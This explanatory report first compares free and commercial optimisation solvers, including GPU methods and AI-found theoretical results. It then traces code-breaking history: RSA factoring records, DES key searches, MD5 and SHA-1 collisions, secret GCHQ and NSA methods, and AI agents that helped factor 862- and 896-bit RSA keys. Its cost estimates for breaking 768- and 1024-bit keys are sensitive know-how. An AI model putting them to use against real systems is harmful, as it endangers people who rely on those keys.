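How well free solvers compare with commercial ones depends on what the user wants. For large network problems, a special kind of linear program, the free solver Clp came second to COPT in December 2025. It took 2.7 times as long as COPT, while the commercial solver MOSEK took 12.5 times as long, according to *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks*. Many users of mixed-integer solvers also want a good plan quickly and don't need proof that it is the best. A newer test, which the software company GAMS describes in *Expanding the Focus Introducing the MIPfeas Benchmark*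 (2026), scores how fast a solver finds good solutions. In results from early 2026, HiGHS scored 4.3 times worse than an average of the commercial solvers. Nvidia's free cuOpt, running on an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, found a valid solution for 225 of 233 problems, against 227 for the commercial average. It proved that a solution was the best possible for only 57, against 180.

### Newcomers who caught up

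Free solvers have trailed for a long time, but several new companies have reached the front quickly. Gurobi showed its first results in late 2008 after 18 months of work, only nine of them spent writing code, and overtook CPLEX during the following decade. Its founders, Bixby, Zonghao Gu and Edward Rothberg, had all already worked on CPLEX.

COPT, from the Shanghai company Cardinal Operations, appeared in 2019. When Koch and colleagues ran their tests, they could use it only for linear programs. By 2023 it led one of Mittelmann's two main linear-programming tests, the one that requires an exact corner solution, and Gurobi took 1.36 times as long. On mixed-integer problems COPT took 1.54 times as long as Gurobi, a lag of about two years if solvers get 22% faster each year. Two other Chinese solvers, Alibaba's MindOpt and Huawei's OptVerse, came third and fourth in the same linear-programming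 test, ahead of MOSEK.

HiGHS started within about a year of COPT, from research that Qi Huangfu and Julian Hall did at the University of Edinburgh and published in 2018. Huangfu is also a co-author of COPT's user guide, so the two teams shared some knowledge. By 2023, COPT, the commercial solver, was 5.7 times as fast as HiGHS on mixed-integer problems. The most likely reason is that Cardinal could pay for more engineers, though nobody has published a comparison of staff or budgets.

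Some of the newcomers' rankings are less reliable than they look. In October 2025 OptVerse beat COPT on the mixed-integer test, where COPT took 1.14 times as long. When Mittelmann shuffled the problems with a new random seed and reran the test, OptVerse's average time rose from 117 to 173 seconds and COPT won easily. A later release of COPT may explain some of its improvement, but not why OptVerse slowed down on mathematically identical problems. Mittelmann had received OptVerse more than three weeks after COPT, and says OptVerse is not available to users. A top rank also means less once strong competitors leave, as Gurobi did in 2024.

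### A new method moves from Google to free GPU code

In 2020 none of the leading solvers used graphics processors (GPUs), as far as Koch and colleagues knew. GPUs are good at dense arithmetic, but solvers work mostly on tables that are almost entirely zeros. In 2021 David Applegate and colleagues at Google published PDLP, a *first-order method* for linear programs. It repeatedly multiplies the table of constraints by a list of numbers and adjusts its answer a little each time. PDLP needs many more steps than a barrier method, but each step is simple and suits a GPU.

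Google's version ran on ordinary processors and was not very competitive. In 2023 it took 17 times as long as COPT to find a solution within a set tolerance. In November of that year, about two and a half years after the PDLP paper, Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang published cuPDLP, free code that runs the method on a GPU. Lu was one of PDLP's original authors. Nvidia then made its own solver, cuOpt, open source in 2025, and the makers of COPT added a GPU version. Mittelmann's results from late 2025 cover 65 problems and set the fastest time to 1:

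| Solver | Runs on | Free? | Time | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPT | H100 GPU | no | 1 | 64 |
| cuOpt | H100 GPU | yes | 1.06 | 62 |
| COPT | ordinary processor | no | 1.19 | 65 |
| cuPDLPx, a successor of cuPDLP | H100 GPU | yes | 1.94 | 61 |
| Google's PDLP | ordinary processor | yes | 20 | 50 |
| HiGHS | ordinary processor | yes | 26 | 49 |

So within about four years of the paper, free software had nearly matched the best commercial product on this task. Of twelve far larger problems, with up to 250 million variables, cuPDLPx solved eight and COPT's GPU version solved five. However, COPT was several times faster on the network-flow and supply-chain problems that both solved.

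Only users with a suitable GPU benefit. Someone with only an ordinary computer gets HiGHS, which is about 22 times slower than COPT on the same kind of hardware. Renting an H100 for an hour is cheap, so money is a smaller obstacle here than for mixed-integer software. Precision is a greater obstacle, because first-order methods approach the exact answer slowly. On a related class of problems, HPR-QP, another first-order GPU code, took about three times as long when Mittelmann tightened the tolerance from one part in ten thousand to one in a million.

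### Licences, benchmarks and source code

Whether a user has a fast solver depends as much on licences as on algorithms. Gurobi became free for academics soon after its launch, which by Mittelmann's account forced CPLEX's owner to make the same offer. University groups, though far from the frontier in compute, have therefore had the best solvers free for over fifteen years. Anyone can also send problems to NEOS, a free public server that runs many solvers, some of them commercial. A small company that wants a solver on its own machines must buy a licence or use a free solver. Companies had fewer free solvers to choose from until late 2022, because SCIP was free only for academic use.

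Koch and colleagues could not say how much each improvement contributed to the commercial solvers' speed, partly because the companies don't disclose what they add. The companies are also wary of each other. IBM, which owns CPLEX, complained that Gurobi had held a CPLEX licence for years while refusing to license its own solver to IBM, and Gurobi made similar accusations in return.

The commercial companies have also made the gap harder to measure. At a conference in 2018, Gurobi advertised that it was 2.69 times faster than IBM's CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than FICO's Xpress, based on 99 selected MIPLIB problems. It apologised at the same conference, but IBM and FICO still demanded that Mittelmann remove their results, and he removed Gurobi's as well. Gurobi later returned, but it withdrew in August 2024 and MindOpt followed that December, as Mittelmann records in *Benchmarks for Optimization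 Software*. His tables therefore no longer show how far free solvers trail Gurobi, and they have not included CPLEX or Xpress since 2018. Users who want that comparison have to run it themselves or rely on narrower tests such as GAMS's.

Around 2000, some developers of SAT solvers also kept their code to themselves. Fichte and colleagues found that the source of siege, a leading solver of that time, seems to be lost, and that the surviving copy of another, BerkMin, would not run on a modern system. The yearly SAT Competition now requires entrants in its main track to release their source code, at least for research. Developers build on each other's work. Glucose, for example, started from MiniSat, a small solver written to be readable, and MapleSat19 descends from an earlier MapleSAT. All three of the modern solvers in the Time Leap Challenge were publicly available, so the free software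 was the frontier. The competition's rule is only part of the reason, because SAT solvers never had a commercial market like the one for mixed-integer software.

### The theorems of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published AI-found solutions to some of the oldest theoretical questions about linear programming. Kalai's (2026) *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* lists a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs.

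The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that the simplex method, which walks along the edges of a polyhedron, could always get between two corners in a number of steps bounded by a fixed polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. The conjecture is false, so no version of the method that only walks from corner to corner can be fast on every problem. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this matters little in practice. The smallest polyhedron in the proof has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to an AI model's calculation that she quotes. Real simplex codes also shift the limits of the problem slightly, so they do not follow the edges exactly, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with such shifts run in polynomial time. Nine months before the disproof, Natura (2026), in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra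 is Strongly Polynomial*, had shown that short paths always exist if the steps may also cross the polyhedron in certain directions.

An algorithm is *strongly polynomial* if the number of arithmetic steps it needs is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem, however many digits the numbers have. Since 1979, mathematicians had known only methods whose bound also grows with the number of digits. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, but commercial solvers store nearly every number to about sixteen digits, so their users seldom have the problem it solves.

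A month earlier OpenAI had published a similar advance on SAT, disproving the hypothesis that 3-SAT, its standard form, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables *n*. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly 2 to the power of *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), with an unstated constant multiplying the exponent. The saving is tiny at realistic sizes. If that constant were 1 and the logarithms natural, the exponent for a million variables would be about 0.7*n*, which is worse than the 0.39*n* of the best earlier method, and the new algorithm would be faster only above around 10^78 variables. Practical solvers instead handle large formulas by exploiting their structure.

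None of these results has yet made a benchmarked solver faster. The newest versions in GAMS's test, HiGHS 1.16.0 and Xpress 10.0.0, came in an update dated 23 November, a day before the linear-programming papers. Earlier theoretical breakthroughs are a mixed guide to whether faster solvers will follow. The ellipsoid method, which in 1979 gave the first polynomial time bound for linear programming, never led to satisfactory software despite serious attempts, according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023). Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 algorithm led to the barrier methods that all the major commercial solvers now include.

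## Code-breaking records: from the first costly break to the cheap one

Code-breaking records give firmer dates than benchmarks of commercial solvers, because anyone can check a claimed factorisation by division, as Scientific American explains. Teams that set records usually report their machine time too. The maker of a commercial solver can withdraw from a benchmark, as Gurobi did, and outsiders then have to guess how far behind the free programs are.

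Much of this history concerns RSA, an encryption system from 1977 whose public key is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who recovers the primes can read the messages and forge signatures. In 1991 the company RSA Data Security published a list of such products and offered cash prizes for factoring some of them. Arjen Lenstra, a Dutch mathematician, won $1,000 that April for factoring the smallest, a 330-bit number, according to ScienceBlogs' *New crypto world record reached* (2019).

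The date of a record is when somebody made the attempt, which may be years after they could have succeeded. The 768-bit factoring record of December 2009 stood for ten years, and RSA Laboratories had already closed its factoring contest by then. Government agencies rarely publish their results and may have broken keys of the same size earlier.

### How the sieves work

The main factoring methods look for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the target *N*. For *N* = 1649, dividing 41² leaves 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6400 = 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves 114, the squares of 114 and 80 leave the same remainder, so 1649 must divide (114 − 80)(114 + 80). The first factor, 34, shares the factor 17 with 1649, which gives 1649 = 17 × 97.

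The remainders 32 and 200 were useful because they have no prime factors larger than 5. The *quadratic sieve* collects huge numbers of such remainders. It saves time because the candidates divisible by a given prime recur at regular intervals. Linear algebra then picks out a set of remainders whose product is a square. The *number field sieve*, which John Pollard proposed in 1988, uses more complicated algebra to work with smaller numbers, which are more likely to have only small prime factors.

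Volunteers can split the sieving among ordinary computers that never communicate with each other. The linear algebra works on one enormous matrix and needs a lot of memory and fast connections between processors, so a small actor may have enough processors for the sieving and still be unable to do the linear algebra.

The textbook estimates of the work are

quadratic sieve: exp[(ln *N*)^(1/2) × (ln ln *N*)^(1/2)]

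number field sieve: exp[1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)]

If we ignore constant factors, the number field sieve needs about a quarter of the work of the older quadratic sieve at 512 bits and about 1/3,400 at 1024 bits. The advantage disappears for small numbers. Januszewski and Heinrichs (2026), in *CUDA-MPQS*, timed the fastest quadratic sieve at about two minutes for a 330-bit number on a 96-core machine, while a standard number field sieve program took more than four minutes.

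In 1994 about 600 volunteers used the quadratic sieve to factor a 129-digit number. Two years later another team used the number field sieve to factor a 130-digit number in "only a fraction" of the computer time, according to *Factorization of RSA-130* (1996).

### 512-bit keys, from a Cray to $75

In August 1999 an international team factored a 512-bit number, the key length that many websites then used. Stefania Cavallar and colleagues describe the work in *Factorization of a 512-bit RSA Modulus* (2000). Sieving took 35.7 years of processor time, spread over about 300 workstations and PCs. The linear algebra then took just over nine days on a Cray C916 supercomputer in Amsterdam, according to *Integer factorization records*.

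Ten years later, in 2009, a calculator enthusiast named Benjamin Moody also factored a 512-bit key, this time alone. Texas Instruments used the key to sign the software of one of its calculators. The factoring took 73 days on a dual-core desktop computer running free programs.

The price soon fell to a level that individuals could afford. In 2012 Zachary Harris, a mathematician who had broken Google's 512-bit email-signing key, told *Wired* that breaking such a key took him about 72 hours and $75 on Amazon's cloud. In *Factoring as a Service* (2015), Luke Valenta and colleagues adapted two free programs so that a non-expert could break one in under four hours, also for $75.

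Moody's run used at most 146 core-days, or 0.4 core-years, about 90 times less machine time than the 1999 break. Clock speeds had risen roughly sixfold, from around 300 MHz to 1.9 GHz, and newer processors also did more per clock cycle, so better software accounts for a factor of fifteen at most. The compute needed to break one key hardly changed after 2009, but Valenta and colleagues removed the wait and most of the required skill by splitting the work over many rented machines and automating the steps.

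The choice of algorithm still matters a lot at this size. In July 2026 Januszewski and Heinrichs factored the 1999 number again, this time with the quadratic sieve. The run took 700.6 GPU-hours on 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $2,500 at $3.50 an hour. That is over thirty times the cost of running the better algorithm on 2015 processors, although a more elaborate version of the quadratic sieve would narrow the difference.

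Larger keys have taken longer to become cheap to break. Thorsten Kleinjung and twelve colleagues factored a 768-bit number in December 2009. Their sieving took almost two years on many hundreds of machines and would have taken one processor core about 1,500 years. In August 2018 Samuel Gross, of the American research organisation Noblis, factored a 762-bit challenge number, which is slightly easier. Even with professional resources, Gross trailed the first team by almost nine years.

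The public record reached 829 bits in February 2020 with free software called CADO-NFS. The sieving took 2,450 core-years, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020). By the formula, an 829-bit number is about six times as hard to factor as a 768-bit one, so it would have taken about 9,000 core-years at the efficiency of 2009. Better software and faster cores together had cut the core-years needed by a factor of nearly four. The same team, Fabrice Boudot and colleagues, also set a 795-bit record on a related problem, the discrete logarithm. They reported that this computation was about 2.25 times as hard as the 768-bit record of 2016 but would have taken 25% less time on identical hardware. That is a threefold gain in three years from software and better-chosen parameters alone.

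### DES, the same search on cheaper machines

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, has a 56-bit key. An attacker who has a sample of text in both plain and encrypted form can search for the key by trying all 2^56 possibilities, about 72 quadrillion. That year, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued in *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* that a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try every key in about 20 hours. They estimated that the machine would cost $20 million, a figure the government's standards bureau disputed.

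For two decades, nobody publicly built a machine to crack the Data Encryption Standard (DES). In June 1997 thousands of volunteers won a contest to find a DES key by searching on their own computers for several months. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, won a similar contest in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine that cost under $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it would take 4.6 days on average to find a key.

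In 2006 researchers at the universities of Bochum and Kiel presented COPACABANA, a machine of 120 reprogrammable chips. It cost less than $10,000 and found a key in under nine days on average. By about 2017 a hobbyist running the free program hashcat on a $1,000 graphics card could expect to find a key in fifteen days.

The rough cost of finding a DES key, calculated as a machine's price multiplied by its average search time, fell about 75-fold between 1998 and 2017, halving every three years. Nearly all of the fall came from hardware, because the attack remained a search through every key. Mitsuru Matsui had found a cleverer attack in the early 1990s, but it needed about nine trillion known message blocks, which few attackers could collect. DES is therefore a useful measure of how quickly cheaper chips alone bring an attack within a small actor's reach.

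### MD5 and SHA-1, where the mathematics did the work

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A *collision* is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint, which lets a forger obtain a signature on one file and attach it to the other. Finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2^64 attempts for MD5, a hash function from the early 1990s, and about 2^80 for its successor SHA-1.

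Hans Dobbertin found a weakness in a component of MD5 in 1996. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced the first full collisions in August 2004, using about an hour on an IBM supercomputer. In March 2006 the Czech cryptographer Vlastimil Klima published a method that took about a minute on a notebook computer, a faster improvement than hardware alone could provide. By 2009 Marc Stevens and colleagues had cut the work to about 2^16 steps, less than a trillionth of the steps needed by trial and error.

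SHA-1 took longer to break. In February 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack that needed about 2^69 steps, 2,000 times fewer than trial and error but still too expensive for researchers who publish their work to carry out. In 2012 Jesse Walker, of the chip maker Intel, projected that a collision would cost $2.8 million that year, falling to $173,000 by 2018 and $43,000 by 2021 if hardware kept improving.

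Marc Stevens, Elie Bursztein and colleagues at Google and the Dutch research institute CWI announced the first SHA-1 collision in February 2017. It took 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of GPU time, and they estimated that the larger phase would cost $110,000 at Amazon's lowest prices. In *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (2020), Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin put the cost of a collision at $11,000 on cheap rented GPUs. They produced a harder and more damaging kind of collision, which took 900 gaming cards two months and cost $75,000.

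Leurent and Peyrin also measured old and new attacks on the same GPU model. The work for an ordinary collision fell from 2^64.7 to 2^61.2, a factor of eleven. The price fell about tenfold in those three years, so better algorithms explain most of the drop, though the two price estimates come from different rental markets. Walker's projection implies about $69,000 for 2020, roughly six times too high, partly because it left out better attacks.

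### How long each break took to become cheap

The table counts the lag from the first public break to later, cheaper ones.

| Target | First public break | Later, cheaper break | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 512 bits | 1999: international team, 300 computers and a Cray | 2009: one hobbyist, one desktop, 73 days | 10 years |
| RSA, 512 bits | 1999: as above | 2012: one mathematician, $75, three days | 13 years |
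| RSA, 512 bits | 1999: as above | 2015: any non-expert, $75, four hours | 16 years |
| RSA, 768 bits | 2009: thirteen researchers, two years | 2018: one researcher at Noblis (762 bits) | 9 years |
| DES | 1997: thousands of volunteers' computers, several months | 2006: university group, under $10,000 | 9 years |
| DES | 1997: as above | about 2017: hobbyist, $1,000 card | 20 years |
| MD5 collision | 2004: supercomputer, one hour | 2006: notebook, one minute | 19 months |
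| SHA-1 collision | 2017: Google and CWI, $110,000 for the main phase | 2020: two academics' estimate, $11,000 | 3 years |

The lags are short where a better method removed the need for a large machine and long where followers had to wait for cheaper chips. Any student could use Klima's method once his paper was out, but a student who understood DES in 1998 still needed the $250,000 that the Foundation spent to break it. Similarly, in the RSA series, the number field sieve was public before 1999, but ten more years passed before a single person used it on a 512-bit key.

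The length of a lag also depends on the starting point. The first SHA-1 collision came twelve years after the theoretical attack, so anyone who took that attack seriously had far more warning than the three-year lag suggests.

### Who could break what in 2015

At any one date, actors of different sizes can break keys of different lengths. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), by David Adrian and colleagues, worked out these limits. People call it the Logjam paper, after the attack it describes. Its subject is Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two strangers agree on a secret over an open line. Breaking it requires a discrete logarithm, for which a variant of the number field sieve works. The estimates, in core-years, were:

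| Key length | RSA | Diffie–Hellman | Within reach of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 0.8 | 10 | individuals and small groups |
| 768 bits | 900 | 36,500 | academic teams |
| 1024 bits | 1.1 million | 45 million | states |

Adrian and colleagues tested the 512-bit row themselves. After a week of preparation for one widely shared prime, they could break connections that used it in about a minute each. Many servers had the same few primes built in, and 82% of the vulnerable ones used a single 512-bit prime. The preparation is therefore worthwhile for an attacker with many targets and much less so for one with a single target. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a machine costing a few hundred million dollars, affordable for a state but not for a university, could do the preparation for one 1024-bit prime a year.

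In 2010, Kleinjung and colleagues thought an academic team might well factor a 1024-bit RSA number within ten years. Nobody has publicly done so yet.

### Two records in sixteen days

On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, of the software company Cognition, announced the factors of an 862-bit challenge number. He used the number field sieve in the free CADO-NFS software, and Cognition's coding agent, Devin, helped move the heaviest parts to GPUs and tune them. The run took about 4,900 GPU-days, including 3,813 for sieving and 467 for linear algebra, and would have cost about $414,000 at market prices, according to kjfriedo in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Lu estimated that the sieving was about ten times as efficient as with the best previous public method.

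On 19 September, Stephen Weis of the AI company Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the company's model Claude (Weis, *RSA-896*, 2026). Claude adapted the same free software to GPUs. The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026). *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026) reports that it ran on up to 2,048 GPUs in the gaps between Anthropic's regular jobs.

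Neither project improved the algorithm. According to the formula, an 862-bit number is about 2.6 times as hard to factor as the 829-bit number factored in 2020, so the software and processors of 2020 would have needed roughly 7,000 core-years for Lu's number. Lu used 13.5 GPU-years, so each GPU replaced about 500 of those older cores. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the chip and how much from the code that made good use of it.

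By the same formula, a 1024-bit key is about thirty times as hard to factor as an 896-bit one and would take about 900 GPU-years, or $28 million at Lu's prices. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates the cost at $30 million. In 2015, Adrian and colleagues judged that only states could break 1024-bit keys. Eleven years later, any company with a large GPU fleet could probably factor one. Factoring a 768-bit key would cost about $26,000 by the formula, which a small company or a modest research grant could cover.

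Google DeepMind published two further results on 1024-bit RSA in November, one of them on forging signatures. In September another team had forged a signature without finding the key, using 1,380 core-years over five months (Schneier 2026, *Entries Tagged "RSA"*). DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, repeated the attack with 391 core-years in under four days. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov 2026) attributes the 3.5-fold reduction in computation mainly to better code and organisation. The attacker must first get the signing device to answer about four billion queries, and DeepMind tested the attack against a software imitation of such a device.

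The other result is a theoretical method that nobody has implemented. By sharing preparatory work among many 1024-bit keys, an attacker could factor each additional key with about a thirtieth of the usual computation. The preparation takes about as much computation as breaking one key, so the method helps only attackers who already have the computing power to break one and have many targets.

RSA keys of 2048 bits, the current minimum for most uses, remain far out of reach. In late November rumours spread that an AI company had found a much faster way to factor, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had commented, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). A forthcoming Anthropic paper is theoretical and does not threaten today's encryption, according to cryptographers and officials in Constantin's *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography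 result is 'very significant'* (2026).

### Whether coding agents remove the skill barrier

The skill required used to cause part of the lag. The team behind the 829-bit record included long-standing developers of CADO-NFS. Even with free software, a newcomer had to choose dozens of settings and keep a computation running for months. Lu got from the first prompt to the factors in about three weeks. According to the study of TLS 1.3, the protocol that secures most web traffic, agents shortened the calendar time of such work by an estimated factor of four to eight.

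These two people had relevant expertise, though. Weis has a doctorate in cryptography from MIT, and both worked at AI agent companies. Their task also suited the agents unusually well because the method was known, the starting code was free, and the answer could be checked by multiplication.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two new attacks that came closer to testing the skill barrier. One weakens HAWK, a candidate standard for signatures meant to resist quantum computers, and the other improves on earlier attacks against a shortened version of the AES cipher. The person who ran the HAWK experiment had no particular expertise in the relevant cryptography and mostly managed the project, according to *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost*. Each attack cost roughly $100,000 in model use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says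 its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. Researchers at the company that built the model still checked the results.

Large computations can also fail in ways that a small trial doesn't reveal. Januszewski and Heinrichs's program kept running totals in single bytes, which can't hold a number above 255. At 140 digits the important totals stayed just under that limit. At 155 digits they passed it and wrapped round to small values. The program then silently discarded an estimated 98% or more of its most valuable finds, and someone had to notice the loss and work out its cause.

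For a distant follower, AI agents mostly move the obstacle from skill to hardware. A hobbyist can now ask an agent to port a sieve to a GPU, but can't borrow 2,048 idle GPUs. Agents could make the most difference for keys of around 768 bits, because the computation now costs about as much as a car and expertise may be the larger expense. Valenta and colleagues had already packaged the expertise for 512-bit keys in 2015, without AI.

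## Secret code-breaking methods and how long they stayed secret

If an intelligence agency had an attack before its first public use, outsiders were further behind than the public records show. In a few cases, the holder of a secret method later admitted having it, or someone else discovered it in use. These cases give rough dates for when the lead began and ended.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

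The best-documented secret is a way of making codes rather than breaking them. In the 1960s, two people had to share a key before they could exchange secret messages, and supplying keys to the armed forces took enormous work. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, came across a wartime Bell Telephone report describing a phone line on which the listener adds noise while the other person speaks and subtracts it afterwards, so that an eavesdropper hears only noise. Ellis explains in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the two people need no shared secret because the recipient helps to hide the message.

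In January 1970 Ellis proved that written messages could work in the same way. The recipient picks a secret number *k*, looks it up in a huge public table and sends the entry *x* to the sender. The sender looks up *x* and the message together in a second table, which gives the coded text. A third table turns the coded text back into the message, but only for someone who also has *k*. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper who has all three and *x* can't work out *k*.

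No real machine could store such tables, so GCHQ needed a formula that behaved like them. Clifford Cocks found one, a special case of RSA, in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large primes and sends the product *N*. The sender raises the message to the power *N*, divides by *N*, and sends back the remainder. With the toy primes 3 and 5, *N* is 15, and the message 2 becomes 2^15 = 32,768, which leaves 8. Because the recipient knows the primes, they can work out that cubing 8 and dividing by 5 leaves the original message, 2. A similar step with 3 also gives 2.

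Two months later, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) described a different method. That autumn Williamson found a simpler version, now known as Diffie–Hellman key exchange, but he didn't write it up until August 1976, according to the timeline in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008).

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography in 1976 and their key exchange method that November. RSA followed in April 1977. GCHQ's lead was about six years for the idea, three and a half for RSA and two for key exchange. The agency released Ellis's account only in December 1997, shortly after his death, when the methods had been public for two decades.

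GCHQ gained little from being first. Cocks recalls that 1970s technology was inadequate and that his colleagues worried about authentication, which means checking that a message or key comes from the right person. He says Ellis learned a solution to that problem from Diffie and Hellman's first paper. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ had the mathematics without seeing its significance, because armies distribute keys down a chain of command and soldiers rarely need to write to strangers. He adds that the British did not see it as a solution to key management, which is hard to reconcile with Ellis's account, since Ellis begins with that problem. But Schneier seems right that they missed digital signatures. Diffie told the *New York Times* that Ellis had said to him, "You did much more with this than we did" (Wayner (1997), in *NY Times on history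 of public key crypto*).

### Differential cryptanalysis and the design of DES

The longest documented lead involves *differential cryptanalysis*, an attack on ciphers such as DES. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in chosen places, then traces the difference through the cipher.

DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds. Each round combines part of the key with half of the message by flipping a message bit wherever the key has a 1. Two messages encrypted with the same key get the same flips, so the places where they differ stay the same, and an attacker can follow them without knowing the key. Only the eight *S-boxes*, tables that replace six bits with four, make the difference hard to predict, and even there some output differences are more likely than others. For the first S-box, one particular input difference produces one particular output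 difference a quarter of the time, compared with one time in sixteen if the outputs were evenly spread. By chaining such likely steps, the attacker predicts the difference near the end of the cipher, then uses pairs of messages that fit the prediction to work out bits of the key used in the last round.

In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team that designed DES, published the rules the team had used to block differential cryptanalysis. One rule caps the chance that a prediction holds through any one S-box at a quarter. Others make small differences spread, so that a prediction has to hold through many S-boxes. The attacker's best remaining option was a pattern that crosses three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round and none in between. IBM arranged the boxes to make this pattern as unlikely as it could,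 and got the chance down to 35 in 8,192, or about 1 in 234. The pattern has to succeed six times in a row over twelve rounds, so the attack needs roughly 234^6, or 1.6 × 10^14, chosen messages. The target's own machine would have to encrypt all of them, over a million gigabytes, so trying every key on one's own computers is easier.

The team knew the method by 1974 and called it the "T attack". After talks with the US National Security Agency (NSA), IBM kept it secret, because publishing the design rules would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. At a workshop in September 1977, outside researchers complained that IBM would not share all its design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA's tests had turned up sensitive information, which the agency had asked it not to discuss publicly, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary*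 (1978). Many people suspected a hidden weakness.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for another thirteen years, until Adi Shamir presented it at a cryptography conference in August 1990. He had developed the method with Eli Biham. Gilmore (1990) inferred in a post that month, *Adi Shamir and Eli Biham reveal "Differential Cryptanalysis"*, that the designers of DES had known about it. The attack was faster than trying every key when DES had fifteen rounds but not when it had sixteen, the number IBM chose, and almost any change to the S-boxes made the cipher weaker. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) reports that a couple of years later Coppersmith privately confirmed that the designers had known.

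The hardening of DES probably helped keep the secret, since anyone who studied only DES had little chance of seeing the attack work well. The breakthrough came from work on FEAL, a Japanese cipher whose designers had called it better than DES in several respects. Bert den Boer's 1988 attack on the original four-round version of FEAL contained some of the ideas. In 1990 Sean Murphy published the method in an attack that needed only 20 chosen messages against the same version. Biham and Shamir say FEAL prompted the first version of their own attack.

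### IBM or the NSA

IBM and the NSA have both been credited with finding the method first. In an online tribute, *Richard "Dickie" George*, the NSA credits George, one of its mathematicians, with creating it and says academics rediscovered it eighteen years later. Counting back from the 1990 rediscovery gives 1972, two years before Coppersmith's date, but the NSA cites no document. The evidence for a still earlier date is hearsay. An Australian intelligence officer told Farquhar (2008), in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, that he believed the cryptographer Gus Simmons had publicly dated the NSA's knowledge to about 1965. Farquhar looked for the statement and could not find it.

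Accounts of the S-boxes conflict too. George told a 2011 conference, "We had to change the S-boxes" (Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011)). The Senate committee had concluded in 1978 that the NSA assisted only indirectly and that IBM made all the decisions. Walter Tuchman of IBM gave Hughes a more detailed account (*IBM's original S-Boxes for DES?* (2004)). He said a computer generated candidate S-boxes that met a list of mathematical requirements, chip designers picked the set that needed the smallest chip, and the NSA took no part in the choice once the requirements were fixed. All three accounts could be roughly true if the NSA influenced the requirements. George had pieced together his version from several NSA teams' notes, which did not all agree.

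If IBM found the method on its own, a rich company with a skilled team was at most a few years behind the NSA, or nine years behind if the 1965 date is right. Universities were at least sixteen years behind. Ordinary users of DES were protected against the method from 1977, but nobody told them what the protection was for.

### A corrected standard and a forged certificate

In 1993 the US standards institute, NIST, issued the hash function SHA, which the NSA had designed. NIST's *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (July 1994) announced a correction for a "technical flaw" that made SHA less secure than had been thought. NSA researchers had found the flaw, according to a NIST press release, but neither agency explained it. NIST approved the corrected version, SHA-1, in April 1995.

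SHA stretches each block of sixteen 32-bit words to eighty by combining earlier words bit by bit. In the original version, the fifth bit of a new word depended only on the fifth bits of earlier words, so an attacker could study each of the 32 positions separately. The NSA's correction rotates each new word by one bit, which mixes the positions. It adds one line of machine-level code, according to *Thoughts on the NSA's correction to SHA* (1994).

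Anyone could now see which line of the original SHA had been at fault, but Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux did not publish an attack on it until August 1998. According to *Collisions of SHA-0 and Reduced SHA-1* (2005), their attack took 2^61 steps, against 2^80 for trial and error, and partly explains why SHA was withdrawn. Xiaoyun Wang, who later broke MD5, had found a slightly faster attack in 1997. Chabaud and Joux's method gave no advantage against SHA-1, so the correction had worked.

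In May 2012 security researchers reported Flame, a spying program found mainly on computers in the Middle East. It could pass itself off as a Windows update because its makers had forged a Microsoft certificate, exploiting a licensing service that still signed with the hash function MD5. Marc Stevens, who had developed the leading public attacks on MD5, examined the certificate and found traces of a *chosen-prefix collision*, a pair of files that have the same hash even though the forger chose how each one begins. The mathematics differed from any published version, and nobody ever announced the method.

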